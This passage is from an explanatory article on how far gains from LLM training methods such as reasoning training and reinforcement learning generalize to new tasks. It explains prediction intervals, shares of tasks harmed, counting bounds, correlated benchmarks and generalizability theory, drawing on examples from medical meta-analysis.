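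Later work supports parts of the pattern. Many newer models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), switching it on or off changed accuracy at imitating survey respondents by no more than 2 points. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark on which extra reasoning helps with arithmetic, algorithms and logic but does little or nothing in 72 other domains. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning brings large gains when models judge other models' answers, including answers to reasoning problems and answers in difficult conversations.

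There are exceptions among symbolic tasks too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on manipulating individual characters, which a simple program can do. Thinking mode made almost no difference to Gemma 4 on four tasks that it could nearly always do without it, and made Qwen 3.6 worse at recognizing palindromes. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes other tasks on which writing out the reasoning can hurt performance, such as learning a grammar from examples. The original comparison is also becoming harder to make. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that newer models write out their reasoning without being asked, so it is unclear whether prompting them to do so still helps, even in mathematics.

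Training on written-out reasoning can help on a wider range of tasks than prompting for it. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes on a larger model's answers to the same questions, either with or without its reasoning. With general-purpose training data, including the reasoning raised average scores on general open-ended tasks by 8.1 to 23.5 points at every size. On general multiple-choice tasks, the effect ranged from −6.1 points for the smallest model to +8.1 for the largest.

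Boizard and colleagues conclude that the answer format, rather than the subject, is the main predictor of whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. Accuracy gains still varied by subject. The largest model gained 21.1 points on open-ended mathematics and 14.7 on multiple-choice mathematics, but 8.1 on general tasks in either format. The training data matters too. When it contained only mathematics, including the reasoning lowered scores on general open-ended tasks by 23.6 points for the smallest model and 1.6 for the largest.

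### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led on average to gains in-domain and losses out-of-domain, and they suggest that the effect depends on the type of reasoning a task needs. On their account, mathematics and programming need structured reasoning, with fixed logical steps and exact syntax, while medical, legal and financial questions need unstructured reasoning, which involves background knowledge and interpretation. They conclude that gains transfer between mathematics and programming but not from either to knowledge tasks.

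To measure how similar the domains are, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 tasks from each benchmark. GPT-4o then labelled each step of the reasoning as planning, execution, checking and so on. They compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence, Σ(p − q) ln(p/q), where p and q are the shares of each type of step in the two domains. The divergence is zero when the mixes are identical.

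The table compares these divergences with the effects in their controlled experiment on the small Qwen model. The effects are in points, calculated from the published scores with equal weight for each benchmark.

| Pair of domains | Divergence | Effect of training on the first, testing on the second | Effect in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming | 0.18 | +1.8 | −1.1 |
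| Mathematics, knowledge | 0.29 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Programming, knowledge | 0.69 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Averaged over the two directions, transfer gets worse as the divergence grows, from +0.4 to +0.1 to −0.8 points. But three numbers would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the whole range is smaller than the ordinary differences between training runs. The direction of transfer seems to matter more. For each of the first two pairs, the effects in the two directions differ by about 3 points, which the Jeffreys divergence can't explain because it is the same in both directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the main components of structured reasoning. That would explain why training on knowledge tasks helped with mathematics, but not why it made the model slightly worse at programming.

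The mathematics run has 12 out-of-domain benchmarks, just enough for a meta-regression with one moderator. With x set to 0 for the seven programming benchmarks and 1 for the five knowledge benchmarks, an equally weighted regression gives β₀ = +1.8 and β₁ = −3.3. The 95% interval for β₁ runs from −6.8 to +0.3, which includes zero, so the data favour the proposed grouping but don't establish it. Much of the difference comes from FinBench, a set of financial problems. Without it, the average effect on knowledge tasks is zero and β₁ shrinks to −1.8.

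Hu and colleagues' other training runs on mathematics provide a better check, and they do not show the same pattern:

| Mathematics training run | Average effect on programming | Average effect on knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, main experiment | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, different algorithm | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, two passes through the data | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama | about −2 | +10.1 |

Only the main experiment fits the claim that mathematics training helps with programming and not with knowledge tasks. In the Llama run, the score on MedQA, a set of medical questions, rose from 20% to 54%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model that much medicine, so it may have learnt to give its answers in a form that the scoring program accepts. Even without MedQA, the gain on knowledge tasks is 4.3 points.

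The 18 models that other groups trained fit the claim better. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, and lost 0.3 on knowledge tasks. But these averages include an Absolute Zero model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11% to 80%.

Even if every run had shown the same pattern, three domains would be too few to identify the reason for it. Knowledge tasks differ from mathematics and programming in many ways besides the structure of the reasoning. For example, they depend more on remembered facts, and a program can't check most real legal or medical advice. Any difference between knowledge tasks and the other two domains would fit the results equally well. More benchmarks from the same three domains would not help to choose between these explanations.

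### Other domains and other explanations

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested domains that can separate some of these explanations. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Their logic problems are about people who always lie or always tell the truth, so they need structured reasoning as Hu and colleagues define it. But training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from training on logic. The puzzle score rose by 3.8 points after training on mathematics and by 26.7 after training on puzzles. In contrast, training on any of the four domains raised the mathematics score by between 18 and 26 points.

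Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few logic problems or puzzles before this training, so almost any practice could bring out its existing mathematical ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a similar explanation based on experiments in six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in earlier training data, improved readily after reinforcement learning on other domains.

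This explanation doesn't easily account for other results. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers four domains. Mathematics was the hardest to improve by training on another domain, and training on database queries lowered the mathematics score by 4 points. The starting models could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues started from a base model with no earlier fine-tuning, which may have had more to gain from learning how to present an answer.

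Whether mathematics training transfers seems to depend on the type of training as well as on the target task. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept their general abilities better than those fine-tuned on worked solutions. These models differed in many other ways, so the team also trained one base model on the same mathematics problems using each type of training. On four benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning, it fell to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on whether the worked solutions came from a model in thinking mode. Some of the fall may be due to format, since both fine-tuned models scored below 6% on two of the four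 benchmarks.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, also tested a suspected moderator experimentally. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in one of four simulated environments and tested them in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training on household tasks did, even though the household tasks look more like laboratory work. Transfer seemed to depend on how much planning an environment required and how much information it gave the agent to process. Four environments are far too few for a meta-regression with two moderators, but Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant details to the descriptions agents received during training, without changing the tasks, and found that transfer consistently improved. This experiment is much stronger evidence than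 the original correlation that the amount of information matters, although it comes from the same four environments.

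## What the variation implies for a new task

In the six-benchmark example, the average effect was 4.0 points and τ was 3.9. Someone who wants to use the method on a seventh task of the same kind needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true effect on that task. Cochrane, which publishes the standard handbook for medical reviews, used to suggest I² for describing variation between studies and now encourages researchers to use prediction intervals instead.

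### Calculating the prediction interval

Let μ be the true average effect over all tasks of this kind. Under the random-effects model, the true effect on a new task is μ + u, where u is a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The laboratory doesn't know μ. It has an estimate, M, with a standard error SE. The new effect can therefore differ from M for two reasons: the new task is not an average task, and M is not exactly the true average. Since the new task played no part in the calculation of M, these two errors are independent and their variances add up to τ² + SE². The 95% prediction interval is

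M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

If the laboratory knew τ exactly, t would be 1.96. Because it has to estimate τ from k benchmarks, it uses a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

In the example, M is 4.0, τ² is 15.35 and SE is 1.71, so the square root is 4.28. Higgins and colleagues, who proposed this interval in 2009, used k − 2 degrees of freedom. With six benchmarks, that gives 4 degrees of freedom, a multiplier of 2.78 and an interval from −7.9 to 15.9 points. The current Cochrane Handbook, in the chapter by Deeks and colleagues, uses k − 1, which gives a multiplier of 2.57 and an interval from −7.0 to 15.0 points.

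There is a good argument for k − 1. If the benchmarks had so many questions that chance error was negligible, the formula would reduce to the textbook interval for the next value from a normal distribution, which uses k − 1. A practical reason is that the prediction interval then matches the corrected confidence interval whenever the estimate of τ is zero. Cochrane's software follows a third convention, using the normal multiplier for the prediction interval if the user chooses a confidence interval based on the normal distribution. Here that would give −4.4 to 12.4. A paper that reports a prediction interval should state the multiplier it used.

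These ranges are for the true effect. The effect measured on a seventh benchmark will include chance error. If that benchmark also has a standard error of 1.5, the range for the measured effect is −7.6 to 15.6.

Running longer benchmarks would hardly narrow this wide interval. With more questions, we would measure each effect more precisely and so estimate τ better, but the effects would still differ as much. SE would not shrink to zero either, because six differing effects leave the overall average uncertain even when each effect is known exactly. The table shows what the interval would be under different test plans if the estimates of the average and of τ stayed the same.

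| Test plan | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| Six benchmarks, as measured | −7.0 to 15.0 |
| Six benchmarks, unlimited questions | −6.9 to 14.9 |
| 24 benchmarks of the original length | −4.3 to 12.3 |
| Unlimited benchmarks | −3.7 to 11.7 |

Adding benchmarks narrows the interval more than adding questions does, but the interval would still include zero no matter how many of either the laboratory added. It can become narrower than the interval in the last line of the table only if the laboratory finds a moderator that explains part of the variation.

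In Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics changed scores on 12 out-of-domain benchmarks by an average of +0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Without standard errors for the individual effects, we can't separate τ from chance error, but the same calculation still gives a prediction interval of −6.6 to 7.5 points for the measured effect on another benchmark of similar length. The interval assumes that the new benchmark is exchangeable with the original 12, which mix programming and knowledge tasks, and it comes from a single training run. On this evidence, the method could plausibly raise or lower the score on a new task by several points.

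### The share of new tasks harmed

Calculating the share of new tasks that the method would harm is more informative than checking whether the prediction interval includes zero. If the six-benchmark interval had been −0.1 to 8.1, it would still have included zero, but the method would harm only about 3% of new tasks.

If the estimates are exact, the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 3.9. Zero is 1.02 standard deviations below the mean, so the method would harm about 15% of new tasks. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, we replace 3.9 with 4.28, the square root from the prediction interval, and the normal distribution with the t-distribution. This raises the share harmed to about 20%.

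Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose that medical researchers routinely report such shares alongside the interval. They divide the effects at the smallest benefit and the smallest harm that would matter to patients, rather than at zero. If the smallest change that mattered in the six-benchmark example were 2 points, 67% of new tasks would have a relevant gain, 11% a relevant loss and 22% neither.

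One example from Siemens and colleagues combines 22 trials of exercise programs for people with heart failure. The programs improved scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire by 7.4 points on average, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval is wider, from a worsening of 5.2 points to an improvement of about 20. Siemens and colleagues treat a change of 5 points as relevant, and the expected share of comparable studies with relevant harm is only 2.6%, compared with 65.2% for relevant benefit.

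Their other example is a set of 16 trials in which the same midwives looked after women throughout pregnancy and birth. The risk of a caesarean section fell by a statistically significant 9% on average, but Siemens and colleagues count only a fall of at least 20% as relevant. They expect a fall that large in 9.4% of comparable studies, and in 90.4% they expect a change too small to be relevant in either direction. A training method with a small, consistent effect would produce similar results, and a paper could truthfully report a statistically significant average improvement.

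Any such share is uncertain because τ is uncertain. In the heart failure example, moving τ from one end of its confidence interval to the other changes the share with relevant harm from 0.1% to 9.1%. The uncertainty is much greater with only six benchmarks. The confidence interval for τ was 2.1 to 10.2 points, which implies that between 8% and 37% of new tasks would be harmed. "About one in five" is a reasonable summary of the six results, but the laboratory can't rule out a share of one in three.

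Siemens and colleagues also describe a simple check that Borenstein suggested. If a prediction interval implies that a treatment sometimes does harm, some of the individual studies should show harm. One of the six benchmarks does. Its effect is −3 with a standard error of 1.5, so its confidence interval, −5.9 to −0.1, is entirely below zero. If all six effects had been clearly positive, a prediction interval reaching well below zero would deserve more suspicion.

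### How often it changes the conclusion in medicine

In medicine, a statistically significant average effect often doesn't rule out zero effect in a new setting. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, recalculated one meta-analysis from each of 3,263 Cochrane reviews. In 920 the average effect was statistically significant, and 479 of those also showed some variation between studies. The prediction interval included zero effect in 347 of the 479 (72.4%). In 97 (20.3%), it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction, so a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome on average might double them in some settings.

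The more the effects varied, the less often the prediction interval excluded zero. It did so in 71.5% of the meta-analyses with an I² below 30%, but in only five of the 206 with an I² above 60%. The other 441 significant meta-analyses had an estimated I² of zero, but even that gave little security. When IntHout and colleagues assumed a true I² of 20%, which is still low, about three-quarters of these prediction intervals included zero.

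Other samples give similar figures. IntHout and colleagues cite a critical care study by Graham and Moran in which the prediction interval included zero in 32 of 50 significant meta-analyses. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study led by Siemens in which the interval included zero in 75% of 261 such meta-analyses.

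An interval that includes zero leaves harm possible but doesn't show that it happens, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of these treatments harm some patients. Of the 347 meta-analyses whose intervals included zero, 199 had at least one study with an effect in the opposite direction from the average, which can happen by chance in a single study. Mátrai and colleagues argue that the high percentages were to be expected, because the meta-analyses were small (a median of four studies in the Cochrane sample) and intervals from so few studies are usually too wide.

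Some treatments can be expected to help in almost any new setting. Riley and colleagues recalculated a meta-analysis of antidepressants for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain, using 22 estimates from trials. Despite considerable variation, the whole prediction interval was on the side of less pain, so they expect a benefit in at least 95% of settings. In 12 trials of inpatient rehabilitation for elderly patients, the average effect was also clearly favorable, but the prediction interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.70 to 2.64, so rehabilitation could lower the odds of recovery in some settings. Both original analyses found a significant average benefit, so the difference is visible only in the prediction intervals.

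### Where the interval breaks down

A 95% prediction interval contains 95% of the true effects only on average, over many repetitions of the whole analysis. To see how far single intervals depart from that average, Mátrai and colleagues simulated meta-analyses under 3,024 combinations of conditions and calculated each interval's coverage, the percentage of the true effects that it contained. When a meta-analysis included few studies, coverage was seldom close to 95%. One method had the right average coverage even with five studies, but about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. A reader with one published interval can't tell whether its coverage is too high or too low.

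Under conditions like those in a real meta-analysis of seven antidepressant trials, intervals from the usual formula had an average coverage of only 80% to 90%, although at least half of them covered 98% or more. The six-benchmark interval should do somewhat better on average, because chance error accounts for a smaller share of the variation between the benchmark results, but it could still be far too wide or far too narrow.

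The formula does worst when the effects vary only a little. The estimate of τ is then often zero by chance, and the prediction interval shrinks to a confidence interval for the average. With an I² of about 33%, a noticeable group of the simulated intervals covered only about 40% of the true effects, even with 30 studies. With 100 studies, average coverage was still 2 or 3 percentage points too low. A paper that finds no variation between a few benchmarks therefore has especially weak grounds for a narrow prediction.

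Statisticians disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Deeks and colleagues encourage using one when there are about five or more. Siemens and colleagues accept five for narrow questions with large, similar studies, and prefer at least ten for broader ones. Mátrai and colleagues advise against presenting the interval with fewer than 15, and want at least 30 when I² is below 50%. Most of the papers in Liao and colleagues' survey fall short of all these thresholds. For those papers, it seems better to publish each effect with its standard error and say that the results can't support a prediction.

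#### Effects that are not normally distributed

The formula also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, and there is no general reason why they should. *The normality assumption on between-study random effects was questionable* (2023) tested this assumption in 7,667 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least ten studies each. The test rejected normality in 15.7% of those with yes-or-no outcomes and 26.2% of the rest, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Because the test misses many real departures from normality, the paper also made a rough correction, which raised the estimated share of meta-analyses with non-normal effects to 10% to 28% for yes-or-no outcomes and 30% to 80% for the others. Differences in risk, the medical counterpart of differences in percentage points, failed the test more often than odds ratios did.

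The imagined method described earlier adds 10 points on one task in three and takes 2 off the others. Its effects average +2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.7. A normal distribution with that average and standard deviation would put 36% of tasks below zero, when the true share is two thirds.

A rare collapse causes the opposite error. Suppose a method adds 2 points on 15 tasks and loses 25 on the sixteenth, a loss like ZR1-1.5B's on FinBench. The average is +0.3 and the standard deviation is 6.7. A normal distribution with those values would put 48% of tasks below zero, but only one in 16 is. It would also put the chance of losing 25 points or more at about one in 11,000. Anyone using it would therefore overestimate the risk of a small loss and greatly underestimate the risk of a large one.

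In Mátrai and colleagues' simulations, moderately skewed or two-peaked effects hardly changed the prediction interval's average coverage, so the interval may be fairly robust. The estimated share of tasks harmed is less robust because it depends on the shape of one tail. It makes sense to plot the individual effects before calculating either.

#### Tasks that are not exchangeable

The formula doesn't take into account what the new task is, so the hospital engineer would get the same interval, −7.0 to 15.0 points, for patients' notes as for another mathematics test. IntHout and colleagues stress that the interval applies only to settings exchangeable with those already studied, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't relax that condition.

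The errors can be large. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked mathematics solutions and found steep losses on tasks needing little reasoning. An interval calculated from mathematics benchmarks alone would not have predicted those losses.

If a moderator explains why the new task differs, the laboratory can calculate the interval for tasks with the relevant feature, using M and τ from a meta-regression. This works only if enough of the benchmarks have that feature.

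Problems with the benchmarks can distort the interval even when the tasks are exchangeable. Riley and colleagues point out that if some studies are biased, the prediction interval mixes variation due to bias with real variation in the effect. For example, if test questions from two of six benchmarks leaked into the training data, the leak would raise both the average and τ, and the interval would not describe tasks without leaked questions.

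### Bootstrap, Bayesian and conformal intervals

A parametric bootstrap partly makes up for having few benchmarks. It draws thousands of plausible values for τ, the average and the effect on a new task, then uses the middle 95% of the simulated new effects as the interval. In Mátrai and colleagues' simulations, this was the method that kept the right average coverage, even with three to five studies. It still assumes that effects are normally distributed, and its intervals tend to be wider than the formula's.

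With few studies, whether the interval includes zero can depend on the method used to calculate it. In the seven antidepressant trials, the drug lowered scores on a depression scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo did. The bootstrap interval ran from a reduction of 8.1 points to an increase of 0.9. Intervals based on the t-distribution were slightly narrower and also included zero, while an interval based on the normal multiplier excluded it.

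A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researcher believes about the average and τ before seeing the results. It updates the prior with the data, then predicts the new effect by averaging over all plausible combinations of the average and τ. If the prior is deliberately vague and chance error is negligible, the resulting interval matches the one from the formula with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A more informative prior can improve on this. With six benchmarks, knowing how much the effects of similar training methods have varied could narrow the range for τ considerably. But two researchers with different priors can get different intervals from the same six results, so they need to justify their priors and show how much the intervals depend on them.

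Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and, in its simplest form, relies on ranks. If seven results are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the seventh has a one-in-seven chance of falling below the other six and the same chance of exceeding them all. The range of the six measured effects, −3 to +8, so has a 5/7, or 71%, chance of containing the measured effect on a new benchmark of the same kind. For Hu and colleagues' 12 benchmarks, the range is −7.3 to +4.0 and the chance is 11/13, or 85%. Unlike the symmetrical interval of −6.6 to 7.5, this range reflects how much bigger the largest loss was than the largest gain. However, a 95% range of this type requires 39 benchmarks.

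*Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (Shi, Imai and Zhang, 2026) combines conformal prediction with information about the new setting. Its method treats each study's pattern of results as a mixture of a few underlying patterns, and uses features such as the study's location and design to predict the mixture in a new population. A similar approach might work for training methods, using features of the task instead of features of the study. It would need a large collection of comparable results, and the new task would still have to be exchangeable with the old ones once those features are taken into account. Shi and colleagues say researchers must use their knowledge of the subject to justify the low-rank assumption that a few patterns are enough.

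The guarantees of all these methods hold only on average over repeated samples, so any one interval can miss far more than 5% of tasks. A tolerance interval is stricter, because it is designed to contain at least 95% of the effects with, say, 95% confidence. For the six benchmarks, it runs from roughly −15 to 23 points if chance error counts as part of the spread, which is too wide to be much use.

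### Counting successes

A simpler approach is to ignore the size of the effects and count the benchmarks on which the method helped. If the method fails to help on a fraction p of all tasks, the chance that it helps on all n tasks drawn independently at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten tasks and p = 26%, that chance is about 5%. So even after ten successes out of ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 26%.

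When there are failures, the calculation adds up the chances of seeing that many or fewer. The table gives the resulting 95% confidence bounds.

| Successes | Largest plausible share of tasks that fail |
|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 58% |
| 8 of 10 | 51% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 29 of 29 | 10% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 92 of 93 | 5% |

To show that at least 95% of tasks benefit, a laboratory needs 59 successes in a row. If the method fails on one task, the laboratory needs 93 tasks in total. The laboratory imagined at the start, whose fine-tuned model improved on eight of ten benchmarks, can't show that its method helps on even a majority of similar tasks.

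The counting bound is weak because it ignores the size of each gain. A gain of 8 points counts the same as a gain of 1, whereas the normal model treats a set of large, similar gains as evidence that losses are rare. If the normal assumption is roughly right, the model gives a much tighter limit from the same data. For the six benchmarks, its upper limit was 37% harmed even with τ at the top of its range, compared with 58% from counting. If the assumption is wrong, the tighter limit may be wrong too, but the counting bound still holds.

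But it holds only under two other conditions. First, the tasks must be drawn independently from the range of tasks that the claim covers. If the developers picked ten benchmarks on which they expected to do well, ten successes are weak evidence about the rest. Second, each success must be real. On a task where the true effect is −1 point and the standard error is 1.5, a benchmark will show a gain about a quarter of the time. If raw gains count as successes, the limit therefore applies to how often a benchmark would show no gain, and that rate can be lower than the share of tasks that the method fails to help. Counting only clearly positive effects as successes reduces this problem but makes a long unbroken run harder to achieve.

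### Generalization as a quantile

A claim that a method helps on at least 95% of tasks differs from a claim about its average effect or its effect on every task. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of generalization on this kind of claim. Earlier research had mostly tried to minimize either a model's average error over domains or its error on the worst domain. A model with a good average can still do badly on a large group of domains. Preparing for the worst case makes a model overcautious, and it is impossible without some restriction on how domains can differ.

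Eastwood and colleagues assume instead that the domains seen in training and those met later come from the same probability distribution, which for medical images might be a distribution over hospitals. They define a model as generalizing with risk t at level α if, with probability at least α, its expected error on a domain drawn from that distribution is at most t. Setting α to 1 gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median, which equals the average if the errors are distributed symmetrically.

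The definition also applies to training methods if we replace "error of at most t" with "effect of at least d". Using the same t-distribution as before, the six-benchmark method generalizes with an effect of at least +4.0 points at the 50% level, about zero at the 80% level and −4.6 points at the 95% level. The claim that a method generalizes therefore depends heavily on the level chosen. Someone trying out a writing assistant might accept 80%, while the hospital would probably want a much higher level.

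Eastwood and colleagues also prove that adding examples and adding domains reduce different errors. A quantile estimated from m domains with n examples each can be wrong about the risk and about the level at which that risk holds. The error in the risk shrinks as n grows, but the error in the level shrinks only as m grows. With few domains, a claimed level of 95% might really be 80%, even with unlimited examples.

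High levels also depend on a part of the distribution that researchers have rarely observed. If we take a set of results at face value, no new domain can be worse than the worst one so far. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the distribution so that it extends further, but the result then depends on how much they smooth it, just as the prediction interval depends on the normal curve.

A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are. The imagined method adds 2 points on 15 tasks in 16 and loses 25 on the other, so it generalizes with an effect of +2 at the 90% level but −25 at the 95% level.

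## Why twenty benchmarks may count as only a few

Benchmarks usually aren't independent evidence, although the counts and intervals so far assume they are. Benchmark builders reuse one another's questions, and many benchmarks share a format, a grader or an underlying skill. A typical paper also tests a single trained model on all of them, so that model's peculiarities affect every result.

### The effective number of benchmarks

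Suppose k benchmarks each give an effect with variance V around the method's true average, and every pair of effects has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is V(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, compared with V/k for independent benchmarks. The k benchmarks therefore estimate the average only as precisely as this number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of benchmarks is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

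| Benchmarks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If some pairs of benchmarks are more strongly correlated than others, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Twenty benchmarks in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family and none between families, count as about 4.8 independent benchmarks.

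You can't detect this problem from a single study's results, because a shared error shifts every benchmark by the same amount and leaves the spread between them unchanged. Suppose V is 16 and ρ is 0.5, so that half the variance is common to all 20 benchmarks. The results will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the usual calculation gives their average a standard error of 2.8/√20, or 0.6, when the correct figure is 2.9. If the method's true average effect were zero, an ordinary t-test would still give a significant result about 65% of the time.

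Medical researchers also treat correlated results as independent when they use cross-validation, which divides a dataset into, say, ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The ten results are correlated because the training sets overlap. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues examined 210 studies from high-impact journals and found that 97% used a test that assumes independence. In their simulations, such tests gave false positives 19% of the time on average instead of 5%, and the rate approached 100% with more repetitions of cross-validation on the same data.

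A better statistical test cannot fully repair the standard design, because a set of correlated results provides only an average and a spread, while there are three unknowns: the true average, the true variance and the correlation. One solution is to change the experiment so that some of the results are independent. For a training method, the nearest equivalent is to train several base models.

### Correlated scores and correlated effects

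In the formula, ρ is the correlation between a method's effects on different benchmarks. If a study were repeated many times with new base models and new training runs, a positive ρ would mean that the method tended to do unusually well on both benchmarks in the same repetitions. Most published correlations are between the scores of different models, so they give only a hint about ρ.

Scores on different benchmarks are often highly correlated. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard and found an "effective dimensionality" of 1.7. This measure would be 1 if all six benchmarks ranked the models identically and 6 if they varied independently and equally. Two of the six, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96.

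Tests on different subjects may give much the same information. Sha and Zhao report an average correlation of 0.95 between MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which range from physics to the humanities. The 20 categories of a benchmark for calling software functions fell into seven groups. Reworking old questions doesn't add much information either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared commonsense benchmarks with their revised versions. With one exception, the revisions kept the original model rankings, and they predicted performance on other tasks no more reliably than the originals.

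Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well some benchmark scores predict others. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In a subset with complete data, two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, and the second separates domains such as coding and competition mathematics.

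They then hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table, with a median error of 4.6 points. In another test, they revealed a model's scores on just five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro, and the median error was 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same table and counted the revealed scores as perfect predictions. In a stricter test on 27 models, they used five randomly chosen scores and data only from models released earlier, and the median error was 4.83 points.

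Such predictions are useful for judging roughly how good a model is, but many training effects are smaller than 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude only that some scores are predictable, and warn that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

A more fundamental reason not to use score correlations as ρ is that strong models beat weak ones on nearly everything, so scores correlate across any wide range of models. Measuring a training method's effect means comparing two versions of the same model, which removes most of that difference in general strength. Two benchmarks could have a score correlation of 0.95 across models scoring from 20% to 90%, even if a training method adds 3 points on one and takes 3 off the other. The sign of a score correlation can also depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found that the correlation between MATH, a set of competition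 problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, was about +0.5 across all their models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, come closer to measuring correlated effects. They trained models of two sizes, 240 million and 1 billion parameters, on nine mixtures of pretraining data and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Within each size only the data differed, so a correlation across the nine mixtures shows whether data that helps on one benchmark also helps on another. For commonsense benchmarks the average correlation was negative at both sizes, so a mixture that raised one score often lowered other commonsense scores. For science benchmarks the average correlation was positive after pretraining, at 0.24 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

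With only nine mixtures, two unrelated benchmarks could easily show a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which selected training data to resemble one benchmark at a time, also found that training choices can move related scores in opposite directions. Data chosen for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, improved another language benchmark but lowered the score on MMLU.

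These results suggest that ρ could be well below the score correlations, in which case 20 benchmarks would count as more than two. However, both experiments compare different training data, whereas ρ concerns repetitions of the same method. A comparison from Fan and colleagues shows why it matters to repeat a test on another base model. Replacing general web text with pages filtered for educational content raised accuracy on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) by 5.0 points in the smaller model but lowered it by 4.4 in the larger. It improved science results in both, by 2.1 and 2.5 points. A team that tested only the smaller model could have run many more inference benchmarks without discovering that the effect reversed in the larger one.

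### Generalizability theory

Benchmarks, questions and base models are separate sources of uncertainty, so it helps to know which to add more of. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps show this by splitting the variation in scores by source. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 22 agent benchmarks. The main results come from nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models at 1,117 tasks. The other 13 benchmarks came from a smaller collection and served as a check.

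Hardy and colleagues treat the logarithm of the odds that an attempt succeeds as a sum of separate contributions from the AI model, the task, the benchmark and the harness, which they call a scaffold. Further terms cover combinations, such as a model that does unusually well on one benchmark or in one harness. They estimate the variance of each contribution.

The next step is to decide what the evaluation is meant to measure. If it is meant to rank models, the signal is the variance between models that persists across benchmarks, tasks and harnesses. Difficulty that affects every model equally doesn't change their order, but a benchmark that favours particular models can, so that effect counts as noise.

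Averaging reduces each kind of noise only if the evaluation includes more of the thing that causes it. With b benchmarks, n tasks in each and h harnesses, the noise is

V(model × benchmark)/b + V(model × harness)/h + V(model × benchmark × harness)/(bh) + V(model × task)/(bn) + V(residual)/(bnh)

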